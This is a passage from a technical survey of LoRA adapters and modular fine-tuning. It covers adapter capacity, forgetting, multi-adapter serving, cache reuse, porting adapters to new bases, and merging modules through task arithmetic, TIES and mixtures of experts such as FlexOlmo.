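$$10{,}000 \text{ problems} \times 32 \text{ attempts} \times 1 \text{ bit} = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

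A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 3 million weights, nearly ten times as many. Earlier experiments found that a network can store about two bits per weight, which would give the adapter even more spare capacity. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on about 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predict, but did not test, that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

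One bit per attempt is a rough figure. A right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model already succeeds nine times in ten, the average is about 0.47 bits, and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing from the reward. A graded reward can carry more than one bit, and some reinforcement learning methods also train the model to predict its surroundings, which could supply much more information per attempt. Even with enough capacity to store the information, a rank-1 change may not be able to express the required behaviour. The evidence that it can comes from the training runs and the 13-weight modules of Morris and colleagues.

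Supervised training uses up an adapter's capacity faster because the adapter learns from every token of an answer. Thinking Machines estimated that typical text contains about one bit of information per token. This is an upper limit because it measures what the model would need to memorise the text exactly, and learning that carries over to new examples should need less.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning using datasets on both sides of the likely capacity limit. MetaMathQA, a set of worked mathematics answers, has 103 million tokens, which about 50 million weights could hold at two bits per weight. OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, has 14.7 billion tokens and would need more than 7 billion weights, as many as the whole model has. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than LoRA and needed fewer examples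 on the web-scale code and mathematics collections, but higher LoRA ranks closed most of the gap on the instruction datasets.

The order of these results fits the capacity argument, but the threshold does not. According to the summary in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on both kinds of data on Llama-2-7B, and rank 256 caught up only on instructions. With adapters on every matrix, rank 64 gives about 160 million weights, three times the estimate for MetaMathQA. Either the bit count is too crude or something other than capacity, such as the training settings, held those adapters back. Thinking Machines acknowledge that they cannot yet predict accurately where adapters stop matching full fine-tuning.

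### How the set-up changes the verdict

When full fine-tuning and LoRA perform about equally well, which one scores higher can depend on the design of the experiment. Alderete and colleagues tested this on classifying users' prompts as safe or unsafe. They used two 400-million-weight models pretrained on the same data: an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write text. Every run trained on the same 29,095 examples. Full fine-tuning updated 396 million weights, while LoRA, at rank 16 on every matrix, updated about 8 million.

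Most conditions had 15 runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of new weights. Before any run, the researchers decided to call the methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within two percentage points of zero. The lack of a statistically significant difference would not be enough by itself.

With learning rates taken from earlier work, the encoder averaged 84.6% after full fine-tuning and 82.6% with LoRA. The interval for the difference ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but its lead could have been more or less than two points. Alderete and colleagues then searched six learning rates for each method. The best rate for both was a quarter of the original, which kept the tenfold ratio between them. However, using the original rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full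 fine-tuning's by only 0.2. At the better rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which met the standard for equivalence.

Part of LoRA's sensitivity may come from how *BA* is scaled. Alderete and colleagues multiplied it by 16, whereas the Thinking Machines setting would multiply it by 2 at this rank. A larger factor makes early updates larger, much as a higher learning rate does.

A researcher who trained one model of each kind could have found a gap of nearly seven points or no gap at all, because LoRA scores varied widely between runs. At the original learning rates, their standard deviation was 2.0 points, against 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The worst LoRA run scored 77.7%, but five of the fifteen scored at least 83.9%, the lowest score from full fine-tuning. After the learning rate was changed, LoRA's standard deviation fell to 0.65 points.

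The form of the answer also mattered. On the decoder, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.8 points when a new output layer predicted the label and by 2.7 when the model wrote the label as a word. When the training examples also included a one-sentence reason after the label, LoRA gained 4.0 points and matched full fine-tuning at about 82.6%. Because the model writes the reason after the label, the reason can improve accuracy only through its effect on training.

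To find out why the reasons helped, the researchers replaced them with other text. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain, while reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the original gain, so the benefit depends partly on how each reason relates to its own prompt. The size of the gain is less certain because the researchers did not fully tune the decoder's learning rates. Halving the original rate raised the score of the LoRA decoder trained on labels alone by 1.67 points.

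The methods differed more on unfamiliar prompts than on the main test. When the decoder was trained to write only the label, it wrongly flagged 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful with LoRA and 46% after full fine-tuning. When the training data included reasons, it flagged 29% with LoRA and 34% after full fine-tuning. These averages are imprecise because the rates varied by as much as 13 to 18 points between seeds. Even so, a two- or three-point difference on the main test was little indication of the twenty-point difference here.

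### Equal scores, different weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such hidden differences in the weights. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different perpendicular directions. Those directions and the output directions they map to are its *singular vectors*, and the amounts are its *singular values*. The vectors with the largest values affect the output most.

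The researchers compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each adapted matrix with all those of the original. After full fine-tuning, almost every strong vector still closely matched an original one. LoRA often added strong vectors that matched none, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call *intruder dimensions*. Formally, a vector *y*<sub>j</sub> of the adapted matrix is an intruder if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

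where the *x*<sub>i</sub> are the original singular vectors and ε is a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. An intruder is still a mixture of original vectors, since together these span the whole space, but no single one of them comes close to it. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to 256. They were absent at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics.

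RoBERTa runs with more intruder dimensions forgot more, predicting the pretraining text worse (a rank correlation of 0.97). The number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. The correlation with forgetting was weaker in Llama-2-7B, at 0.59.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers scaled down the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model with a rank-256 mathematics adapter, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and reduced forgetting by a third. Scaling down an original vector of similar strength increased forgetting instead. So intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting, and weakening them often does little harm to accuracy on the new task.

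LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these comparisons, even at equal task accuracy, but it forgot more at high learning rates. Keeping the scaling constant α at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, also led to more forgetting and more intruder dimensions, with the same task accuracy. Thinking Machines also keep α constant, but their experiments measured only learning, so the results don't show whether that choice has similar drawbacks.

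The advantage also disappeared when one adapter followed another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the base before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. Keeping the six adapters separate avoids this build-up.

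### Does a frozen base prevent forgetting?

It does not while the adapter is active, as the English losses of the French adapters showed. *Learning When to Adapt* (Zindari, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to LoRA applying the same correction to every input.

A simplified version of their argument needs only one number. Suppose half of all inputs belong to the new task and need a correction of 1, while the other half are ordinary inputs and need none. A fixed correction δ then has an average squared error of

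$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$$

This is smallest at δ = ½, which makes half the change the new task needs and an unwanted change everywhere else. The same compromise applies to full fine-tuning, since it also produces one fixed matrix. The conflict is this severe only if both kinds of input occupy the same directions. If the new task used directions that ordinary text never uses, one matrix could work for both. In practice, developers often train on the new task alone, so nothing in the data pulls the correction back towards zero.

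**Gated LoRA.** Zindari and colleagues let the correction vary with the input. Their method, DISeL, places a gate between LoRA's two matrices for each unit of rank:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} B\,G(x)\,A\,x$$

*G*(*x*) is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, the gates, range from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). A small trained layer computes them from the input. In the main experiments, the gates started at about 0.05, and training opened them where doing so reduced error on the new task. The gates are never trained on ordinary text, so the method depends on them staying mostly closed by default.

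Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics with DISeL solved around 60% of a set of school problems and stayed close to the base model's average on 14 unrelated tests. LoRA did well at low ranks, but at the highest ranks it lost about 4 to 8 points on the unrelated tests across the Llama and Mistral experiments. In the middle layers of the Llama model, DISeL's gates averaged 0.41 on mathematics, 0.32 on code and 0.18 on general text.

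The gates were less selective in a Mistral model trained on code. In its late layers they averaged 0.33 on code and 0.31 on general text, yet the model kept its general abilities. So selective gating may not fully explain the result, and the gates may also help by shrinking the whole correction. Because the correction changes with each input, a developer cannot merge it into a fixed base matrix.

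**Neutral residues.** Signe Talla and colleagues also use gates, but train them with examples of text on which they should stay closed. They add a gated feed-forward block beside each original one, which increases the model's size by about 20%. During training, they mix in some English text and penalise any output the new blocks produce on it. They take this text from Wikipedia because developers often lack the original pretraining data.

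With neutral residues, the model learned French while losing little of its English. When 10% of the training data was English, its English prediction error rose from 0.663 to 0.668, and its French error ended at 0.793. LoRA, with the same data and about as many new weights, reached 0.730 on English and 0.818 on French. Full fine-tuning learned French best, at 0.758, but its English error rose to 0.811. The pattern was similar for Google's Gemma-2B, which averaged 53.2% on English tests before training on French. Afterward it averaged 53.3% with neutral residues, 51.2% with LoRA and 49.8% with full fine-tuning.

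Another approach, **sparse memory**, stores new facts in weights that other inputs rarely use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer in place of one feed-forward network. The layer holds a million slots, each with a trained key and value. For each token, the model finds the slots whose keys best match the token's vector and adds up their values, weighted by the match. It reads only 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups, so any one prediction does not use most of the memory.

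Even when a model reads few slots, updating all of them can cause forgetting, because some help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues score a slot highly if the current batch uses it often and ordinary text uses it rarely, much as a search engine scores words. They then update the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freeze everything else. A single fact typically involved 100 to 500 slots, but in the examples they show, updating 25 to 100 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

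Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. The model was pretrained with a memory layer, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models after pretraining and also reports little forgetting on factual questions, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both papers focus on facts, which a developer could instead supply by letting the model look up documents. Neither shows that the method can teach a skill such as programming.

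The table gives the losses each group measured on old abilities. The French results are from training without any English.

| Experiment and measure | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new facts: fall in score on other questions (Lin and colleagues) | 89% | 71% | Sparse memory: 11% |
| French: rise in English prediction error (Signe Talla and colleagues) | 32% | 16% | Plain adapters: 9%; neutral residues: 3% |
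| Five language-understanding tasks on RoBERTa: perplexity on general text, 6.4 before training, lower is better (Zindari and colleagues) | About 150 | About 30–100 | DISeL: about 9 |

Each group trained the baselines it compared its method with, and the settings affect the size of the gaps. In the RoBERTa experiment, Zindari and colleagues tuned DISeL's gates separately for each task and broke ties in favour of less forgetting. Lin and colleagues chose the better training algorithm for each method, which was SGD for sparse memory and AdamW for the two baselines. With SGD, one LoRA setting lowered the score on Natural Questions by only about a third, from 0.14 to 0.09, but it also learned fewer of the new facts. Sparse memory still forgot least when all three methods used AdamW.

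Full fine-tuning can even forget slightly less than LoRA while learning the new language about as well. Signe Talla and colleagues tried several learning rates with 10% English in the data. At a low rate, full fine-tuning brought French error down to 0.840 and left English error at 0.705, while LoRA reached 0.842 in French and 0.716 in English.

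## How does one running base serve many modules?

Keeping adapters separate lets a provider restore the base at any time, but one server may have to run hundreds of different adapters at once. The server can do this efficiently because the multiplication by the frozen matrix *W* is the same for all of them.

### Mixed batches

Suppose three requests arrive together, two for adapter 1 and one for adapter 2. At each adapted matrix, with LoRA's scaling factor included in *B*, the server has to compute

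$$y_1 = Wx_1 + B_1A_1x_1, \quad y_2 = Wx_2 + B_1A_1x_2, \quad y_3 = Wx_3 + B_2A_2x_3$$

The system puts three inputs side by side and multiplies them all by *W* in one operation. It then runs the first two through adapter 1 and the third through adapter 2, and adds each adapter's output to the matching output from *W*.

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor reads all the weights from memory. With a single request, it does very little arithmetic with each weight. Batching helps because the processor reads *W* once per step for all the requests. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that one step took 11 milliseconds for a single request and 13 for a batch of 32, or about 27 times as many tokens per second. With longer texts, the step went from 17 to 34 milliseconds because the processor also has to read each request's stored text separately.

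Folding in makes mixed batches impossible. The two adapters turn *W* into two different matrices, *W* + *B*₁*A*₁ and *W* + *B*₂*A*₂, and no single multiplication serves both. The provider must either hold a full copy of the model for each adapter or subtract one adapter and add the next between batches while other customers wait. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested the second option. With one adapter, folding was faster than separate computation, but with more than two, its performance declined because switching took so long.

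Mixed batches need special software because standard routines for multiplying many matrices at once require matrices of the same shape. Punica's routine groups the requests that use the same adapter, then multiplies each group by its *A* and then by its *B*. On one Nvidia A100 processor, Llama-2-7B with rank-16 adapters produced about 1,044 tokens per second, whether all requests used the same adapter or each used its own. vLLM, a widely used serving program, reached 1,140 with no adapters. The twelvefold gain in throughput that Chen and colleagues highlight is relative to systems that could batch only requests for the same adapter and often handled just one to three at a time.

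S-LoRA stores all the adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copies to the graphics processor only those that the current batch needs. Chen and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds to copy a whole adapter, compared with roughly 30 for one step of text generation, so a new request can usually join at the next step. Sheng and colleagues compared the number of requests S-LoRA and two alternatives completed per second on Llama-7B with rank-8 adapters, again on one A100.

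| Number of adapters | S-LoRA | A folded copy of the model per adapter | One adapter at a time, swapped between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

Throughput barely falls as the collection grows from 100 to 2,000 adapters, because the batch size limits how many are active at once. The comparison in the last column is unfair to the library tested, which also lacked other optimisations. Support for mixed batches has since become common, and Thinking Machines notes that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both offer it.

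### A memory budget

Thinking Machines' count for Llama-3.1-8B gives a sense of the sizes. At rank 256 on all layers, an adapter has 0.70 billion weights. The count is proportional to the rank, so at rank 16 it is

$$0.70 \text{ billion} \times \frac{16}{256} \approx 44 \text{ million weights}$$

or 88 MB at two bytes each. A hundred such adapters add about 9 GB to the 16 GB base. The total of 25 GB fits on a single large graphics processor, unlike a hundred full copies. With S-LoRA's arrangement, a batch of 32 requests needs at most 32 adapters on the processor, which is 2.8 GB.

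The texts a model is processing can take up far more memory than the adapters. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, the model stores their keys and values in every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value in each, so every token takes up 131 KB. An 88 MB adapter takes as much memory as about 670 tokens of text, and a document of 100,000 tokens takes 13 GB.

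S-LoRA keeps adapters and the attention keys and values cached for each text in one pool of memory. It divides the pool into pages that each hold one vector as long as the model's token vectors. The cache takes up pages in proportion to the text's length and an adapter in proportion to its rank, so either can use pages that the other frees.

### Keeping customers apart

Customers who share a base also compete for it. If one suddenly sends hundreds of requests, the others have to wait, even though they use different adapters. *FMplex* (Shastri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a "virtual foundation model" with its own queue, adapter, output layer and usage record. This looks like a private model to the customer, but many tasks run on one shared base, which may process text, images or time-series data.

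A scheduler divides the base's time according to weights that the provider sets. Each request gets a start tag *S* and a finish tag

$$F = S + \frac{l}{w}$$

where *l* is the expected processing time and *w* is the task's weight. While a task has requests waiting, each one starts where the previous one finished, and the scheduler serves the lowest start tags first. If a request takes 20 milliseconds, a task of weight 1 moves back by 20 after each one, while a task of weight 3 moves back by only 6.7 and so gets about three turns for every one of the other's. Batching makes each request cheaper than *l*, so the scheduler corrects the tags after every batch. Without that correction, it would charge tasks for time they never used.

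Shastri and colleagues tested FMplex on MOMENT-Large, a model for time series such as heart recordings. Two tasks with scheduling weights of 3 and 1 each sent 60 requests per second. FMplex completed 83 requests per second in total and scored 0.98 on a fairness scale where 1 is a perfect match to the weights. An older scheduler that did not batch requests was just as fair but completed only 37 per second, while batching in order of arrival scored 0.69 for fairness. In another test, the task with the higher weight rose from 5 to 500 requests per second. FMplex kept the two tasks close to their 3:1 shares during the burst and soon returned to normal after it.

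The gain in capacity depends heavily on load. On a cluster of 16 small graphics processors, FMplex hosted up to six times as many tasks as a system with one base copy per task when demand was low and memory was the limit. At moderate and high demand, when computation was the limit, it hosted only 8% and 12% more. Adapters also cut the throughput of ten tasks sharing a base from 72.7 requests per second to 39.5. FMplex shares the base computation but then runs incompatible adapters one after another, which probably explains why it lost so much more speed than Punica. Shastri and colleagues propose using systems such as Punica underneath FMplex for language models, but they did not compare FMplex with any of them.

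Providers can share a base during training as well. Xue, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *MuxTune*, point out that thousands of developers fine-tune a handful of bases through providers' services. In the provider documentation they cite, from 2023 and 2024, OpenAI offered seven and Google three. MuxTune trains many customers' adapters on one frozen base by stacking their examples into a common batch. For two customers with inputs *X*₁ and *X*₂, one on top of the other,

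$$\begin{pmatrix}X_1\\X_2\end{pmatrix}W = \begin{pmatrix}X_1W\\X_2W\end{pmatrix}$$

and the error signals pass back through *W* in separate rows in the same way. Each customer's loss comes only from their own examples, and *W* itself never changes, so one customer's data can't affect another's adapter. If someone sets the learning rate too high and their numbers overflow, the damage stays in their own rows.

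Stacking alone helps less in training than in serving, because training examples already keep the processor busy. In one test, Xue and colleagues stacked eight tasks and gained only 12% in throughput. MuxTune therefore also alternates between groups of tasks, so that one group computes while another waits for data to travel between processors. On Nvidia A40 processors, it trained up to 2.33 times as fast as a standard library that gives each task its own base, and up to 1.85 times as fast as a version of S-LoRA's batching that the researchers adapted for training. With 32 tasks, separate copies would need 5.29 times as much memory as MuxTune, while the S-LoRA version needed only 1.46 times as much, so most of the memory saving comes from sharing the base. The 5.29 figure is partly a projection, because the separate copies ran out of memory after 15 tasks.

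"Isolation" in both projects means that customers get their share of computing time and that their training runs don't disturb each other. Neither group tested whether a hostile customer could read another's data.

### Switching adapters in mid-conversation

Many applications now call several adapters on one text. A base model might answer a question about a long document, then one adapter might check the answer for invented facts and another for unsafe content. Each switch causes a problem with the stored keys and values, known as the *key-value cache*.

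Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text can't change its keys and values, and the model can compute them once and cache them. But the cached entries depend on the weights that computed them. An adapter on the key and value matrices would have produced different entries for every token in the document. Even an adapter on only the feed-forward part would have changed the entries from the next layer on, because it changes the vectors that later layers receive. The server therefore has to run the whole text through every layer again before it can generate the first token with the adapter.

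It also has to store the results separately. *ForkKV* (2026) notes that when software agents work in a group and each uses its own adapter, every agent processes and stores the same long input again. If five adapters read a 100,000-token document on Llama-3.1-8B, their caches together take 66 GB, while the adapters take less than half a gigabyte at rank 16. *ForkKV* proposes splitting the cache into a shared part and a private part.

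Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid the problem by leaving the earlier text alone. Their adapter takes effect only from a short trigger sequence at position *s*. For the key of token *t*, this means

$$k_t = \begin{cases} W_K\,x_t & \text{if } t < s \\ (W_K + \Delta_K)\,x_t & \text{if } t \ge s \end{cases}$$

where Δ<sub>K</sub> is the adapter's change to the key matrix. Queries and values follow the same rule. Before the trigger, every internal vector is identical to the base model's, so the adapter can use the base's cache as it stands. With 10,000 tokens of conversation and a 20-token trigger, an ordinary LoRA adapter has to process 10,020 tokens before it starts to write, while an activated one processes 20. The base can also use a cache that an activated adapter built for the text before its trigger, and any number of these adapters can share one.

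Serving software needs a small change to allow this. vLLM divides the cache into blocks and labels each with a code computed from its tokens, the preceding block's code and the adapter's identity. Two adapters therefore never share a block, which is the right default for ordinary LoRA. In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) left the adapter's identity out of the code for blocks before the trigger. In the best case, adapters then produced their first token more than 100 times faster and finished a 16-token reply 58 times faster. The gains are greater for larger models and longer texts. These figures cover only the adapter's own step, and the saving over a whole exchange is smaller because the base model still takes the same time to write its answer.

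The method has drawbacks. An ordinary adapter can change how the model processes the document, whereas an activated one has to use the base's processing of it. Greenewald and colleagues think this is why an activated adapter sometimes needs a higher rank, though they never went above 32. They found no loss of accuracy compared with LoRA, but Li and colleagues mention a slight loss on more complex tasks, such as those with longer answers. The base also has to reprocess any text the adapter generated before continuing from it. And developers have to train adapters this way from the start, so the method doesn't work with existing ones.

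Researchers have tried approximations for existing adapters. *LRAgent* (2026) keeps one copy of the base's part of the cache and stores each adapter's contribution in compressed form, as the short vector *Ax* instead of the full *BAx*. On Llama-3.1-8B at rank 16, that would be 16 numbers per token and layer for the values instead of 1,024. The result is approximate because each adapter changes the inputs to later layers, which slightly changes the base's part there too. *LRAgent* relies on the finding that these differences are small, and even shares the keys completely. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines the simplest shortcut, in which an ordinary adapter reads the base's cache unchanged, but reaches only a qualified conclusion about how much quality is preserved. Its quality tests and efficiency measurements used texts of different lengths, so it does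 not show both the quality loss and the saving for the same case.

Training an adapter further can invalidate the entries already cached for it. *LOCAL* (2026), a design for agents that train their adapters on the device where they run, reuses a stored entry only if the text, the adapter and the adapter's version all match.

### When the base changes

A LoRA module works only with the version of the base it was trained on, because a new round of pretraining changes what the directions it relies on represent. If the new base has wider vectors, the module's matrices also have the wrong shape. The customer can reuse their data and instructions, but not the trained weights.

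A provider with 100 customer modules must therefore retrain all 100 for every new base or keep the old base running beside the new one. For an 8-billion-weight model, keeping the old base takes another 16 GB of memory, and requests for the two bases can't share a batch. To limit disruption to the software around the model, Greenewald and colleagues suggest that applications call a fixed function, such as "check this answer against the document", while developers replace the adapter behind it with each new base. The application could then stay the same, but someone would still have to train and test the new adapter.

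Some researchers have tried to translate a finished adapter by finding matching directions in the old and new models. Ramp Labs reimplemented one such method, Cross-LoRA, and used it to move adapters to Qwen3-8B. Averaged over 14 multiple-choice tasks, the new model scored 66.7% without an adapter, 68.5% with translated ones and 79.5% with LoRA adapters trained from scratch. The translation therefore recovered

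$$\frac{68.5 - 66.7}{79.5 - 66.7} \approx 14\%$$

of the gain from training. Papers on translation often divide the two scores instead, which here gives 68.5/79.5, or 86%. That sounds much better, but the new model with no adapter at all would get 84% by the same measure.

Ramp Labs' own method, PorTAL, reached 79.2% on Qwen3-8B, or about 98% of the gain. As in the move to Gemma, the researchers kept the task vectors and refitted only the conversion layer. Refitting needed about 500 examples per task to reach 77%, half as many as training a LoRA from scratch. For the headline comparison, they chose the best pass through the data by its score on the test questions, which somewhat inflates the score of every trained method. PorTAL did much worse than its average on three of the harder tasks, OpenBookQA, WinoGrande and HellaSwag. On the last two, which test common sense, it recovered about 57%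 and 61% of the gain.

These results help a provider who adopts such a system before training the modules. An ordinary LoRA adapter has no task vector to carry over, so its owner must translate or retrain it. PorTAL also needs examples of each task for every new base, and a provider may not have them if customers supplied the data and later had it deleted.

Ramp Labs tested moves to a larger model and to another family. By contrast, a minor revision of the same base may change its vectors only a little, so an old adapter may still partly work. That could make the problem harder to notice, because the matrices still fit and the server reports no error. The provider would have to rerun the customer's tests to find out whether the module still performs its task.

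## Can separately trained modules be joined into one model?

A server that holds many separate modules normally applies one at a time, which is little help with a question that needs two skills, such as solving a mathematics problem by writing code. Developers can join modules by adding up their weight changes, which takes almost no computation but works poorly when the changes are large or conflict. They can also keep each module as a separate expert and train a router to combine the experts' outputs. This has worked much better, but it makes the model larger and slower.

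### Adding up weight changes

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the *task vector*, the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{fine\text{-}tuned} - \theta_{base}$$

Anyone who has several models fine-tuned from the same base can add their task vectors to it:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{base} + \lambda(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots)$$

The developer chooses the scaling factor λ. With one task vector and λ = 1, the result is simply the fine-tuned model.

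If a base model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and fine-tuning gives (1.4, 2.0) for task A and (1.0, 1.7) for task B, the task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.3). Adding both to the base gives (1.4, 1.7), which contains both changes in full. Averaging the two fine-tuned models gives (1.2, 1.85), with each change at half strength.

This works because the two tasks changed different weights. If B's task vector were (−0.4, −0.3), the first weight would return to 1.0 and task A would lose its only change. The name for this is *interference*. In a real weight matrix, an input *x* from task A gives

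$$(W + \Delta_A + \Delta_B)\,x = Wx + \Delta_A x + \Delta_B x$$

The last term is a correction that wasn't learned for task A. It does no harm if Δ<sub>B</sub> maps A's inputs to nearly zero. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes addition as relying on tasks that use nearly perpendicular parts of the weight space. The survey also warns that a network is highly nonlinear, so the combined changes can interact in ways that simple addition doesn't predict.

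LoRA modules can be added in the same way, and Roland and colleagues tested such sums alongside GRAM. The developer has to add the products *B*₁*A*₁ and *B*₂*A*₂, because adding the thin matrices before multiplying them would create cross terms, *B*₁*A*₂ and *B*₂*A*₁, that no training run produced.

### Resolving conflicts with TIES

*TIES-Merging* (2023) tries to reduce interference before adding anything. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out the two problems it addresses: fine-tuning leaves many small, noisy changes, and different models push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES has three steps:

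1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, multiply the result by λ and add it to the base.

Suppose three models changed two weights as follows, and the first step removes every change smaller than 0.1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's change | +0.60 | +0.03 |
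| Model B's change | −0.20 | +0.50 |
| Model C's change | +0.40 | −0.04 |
| Plain average | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| TIES, before scaling by λ | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Plain averaging cuts B's large change in weight 2 to a third of its size, even though A and C barely changed that weight. TIES keeps B's full change. For weight 1, TIES uses the changes from A and C and discards B's. If B's task depended on that change, the merged model will be worse at that task.

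Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Weaving*, compared plain addition and TIES on versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned separately for dialogue, reasoning, mathematics and code. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 51.9%, plain addition 52.4% and TIES 56.3%. Their own method, SkillWeave, scored 62.5%. It merges the task vectors to estimate their shared part, adds that to the base, and compresses the rest of each task vector into a small "skillpack". The updated base then runs with one skillpack at a time, even when a question needs two specialities.

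The SkillWeave paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.29 between the updates for different domains and interprets this as a sign of conflict. But two unrelated vectors with billions of entries would have a cosine near zero, so 0.29 also means that the domains had a good deal in common, which may be why merging the shared part helped. The abstract claims that a SkillWeave model with 9 billion weights surpasses one with 32 billion, but in the paper's results on agent tasks it only comes within 5% of the larger model.

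Merging works worst after heavy training. Morrison and colleagues averaged separately trained copies of a 7-billion-weight model as a comparison for BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), their method of training experts separately and combining them. The original model scored an average of 31.3 out of 100 across seven kinds of test. The merged model scored 36.9 when the copies had gone through only post-training, but it scored 6.5 and could barely function when the mathematics and code copies had also gone through mid-training. Morrison and colleagues suspect that mid-training moved the copies too far apart. They tried only averaging here, so TIES might have prevented some of the loss.

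### Keeping the experts separate

A mixture of experts avoids most of this problem because the feed-forward networks, which hold most of a layer's weights, stay whole. For a token's vector *x*, the router computes a share *p*<sub>i</sub> for each expert, and the layer adds up the outputs of the experts with the largest shares:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Two experts can now contain opposite changes without cancelling them, as long as the router gives the right one a larger share.

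*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), or BTX, trains several copies of one pretrained model, each on its own subject, with no communication between the runs. It then joins the copies into one model by keeping their feed-forward networks as experts and averaging the attention layers and other remaining weights. The joined model needs further training to teach the router and repair the effects of averaging. This training requires data from every subject in one place.

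Hospitals and companies often can't share their data, so *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs no joint training. The method starts with a 7-billion-weight public model trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public model, and trains only one of them on its private data. The other expert and the attention layers stay frozen, so every owner's expert learns to work with the same fixed weights.

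The router is also built from separate parts. It has one row of weights per expert, and each owner trains only its own row, starting from an average of vectors that represent its documents. Joining the model means stacking the rows. Because each private expert was trained alongside only the public expert, and not the other owners' experts, FlexOlmo subtracts a small amount from each private expert's router score. A private expert then ranks above the public one only if its original score was higher by more than that amount.

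The researchers tested four experts, for public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The public model averaged 36.9. The joined model averaged 46.7, or 47.8 after the researchers briefly tuned its router on public text. When they trained the experts without the frozen partner, the joined model averaged only 38.8. BTX scored 40.0, but it was at a disadvantage because the researchers could give it only public data for its joint training. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together reached 51.5, so keeping the data apart lowered the average by about four points.

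### Taking an expert out again

A data owner can withdraw from FlexOlmo by deleting its expert and router row. The private data never changed the frozen weights, so no weight trained directly on that data remains. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed.

Contributing an expert exposes a little of the owner's data. The researchers took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and had the model generate ten continuations from the first 32 tokens of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.7% with the mathematics expert installed and 0.1% for a public model not trained on the collection. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with a formal privacy guarantee.

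Size is another drawback, as FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights with eight experts. *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that this was a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project that wants Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies to contribute experts and run the combined model on ordinary hardware. Ai2, the American non-profit that developed FlexOlmo, had no part in the Danish work.

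*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the public expert from each private one and keeps only a low-rank approximation of the difference, in effect turning a finished expert into a LoRA module. The resulting model averaged 47.18 across the tests with 10.75 billion weights, while the model with full-size experts averaged 45.46 with 33.27 billion. Reasoning tasks needed higher ranks than knowledge tasks. However, the researchers chose the best rank for each expert on the same tests they report, which favours FlexMoRE. They used FlexOlmo's existing experts, so the experiment provides no evidence yet about Danish data.

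### BAR: a whole training pipeline per expert

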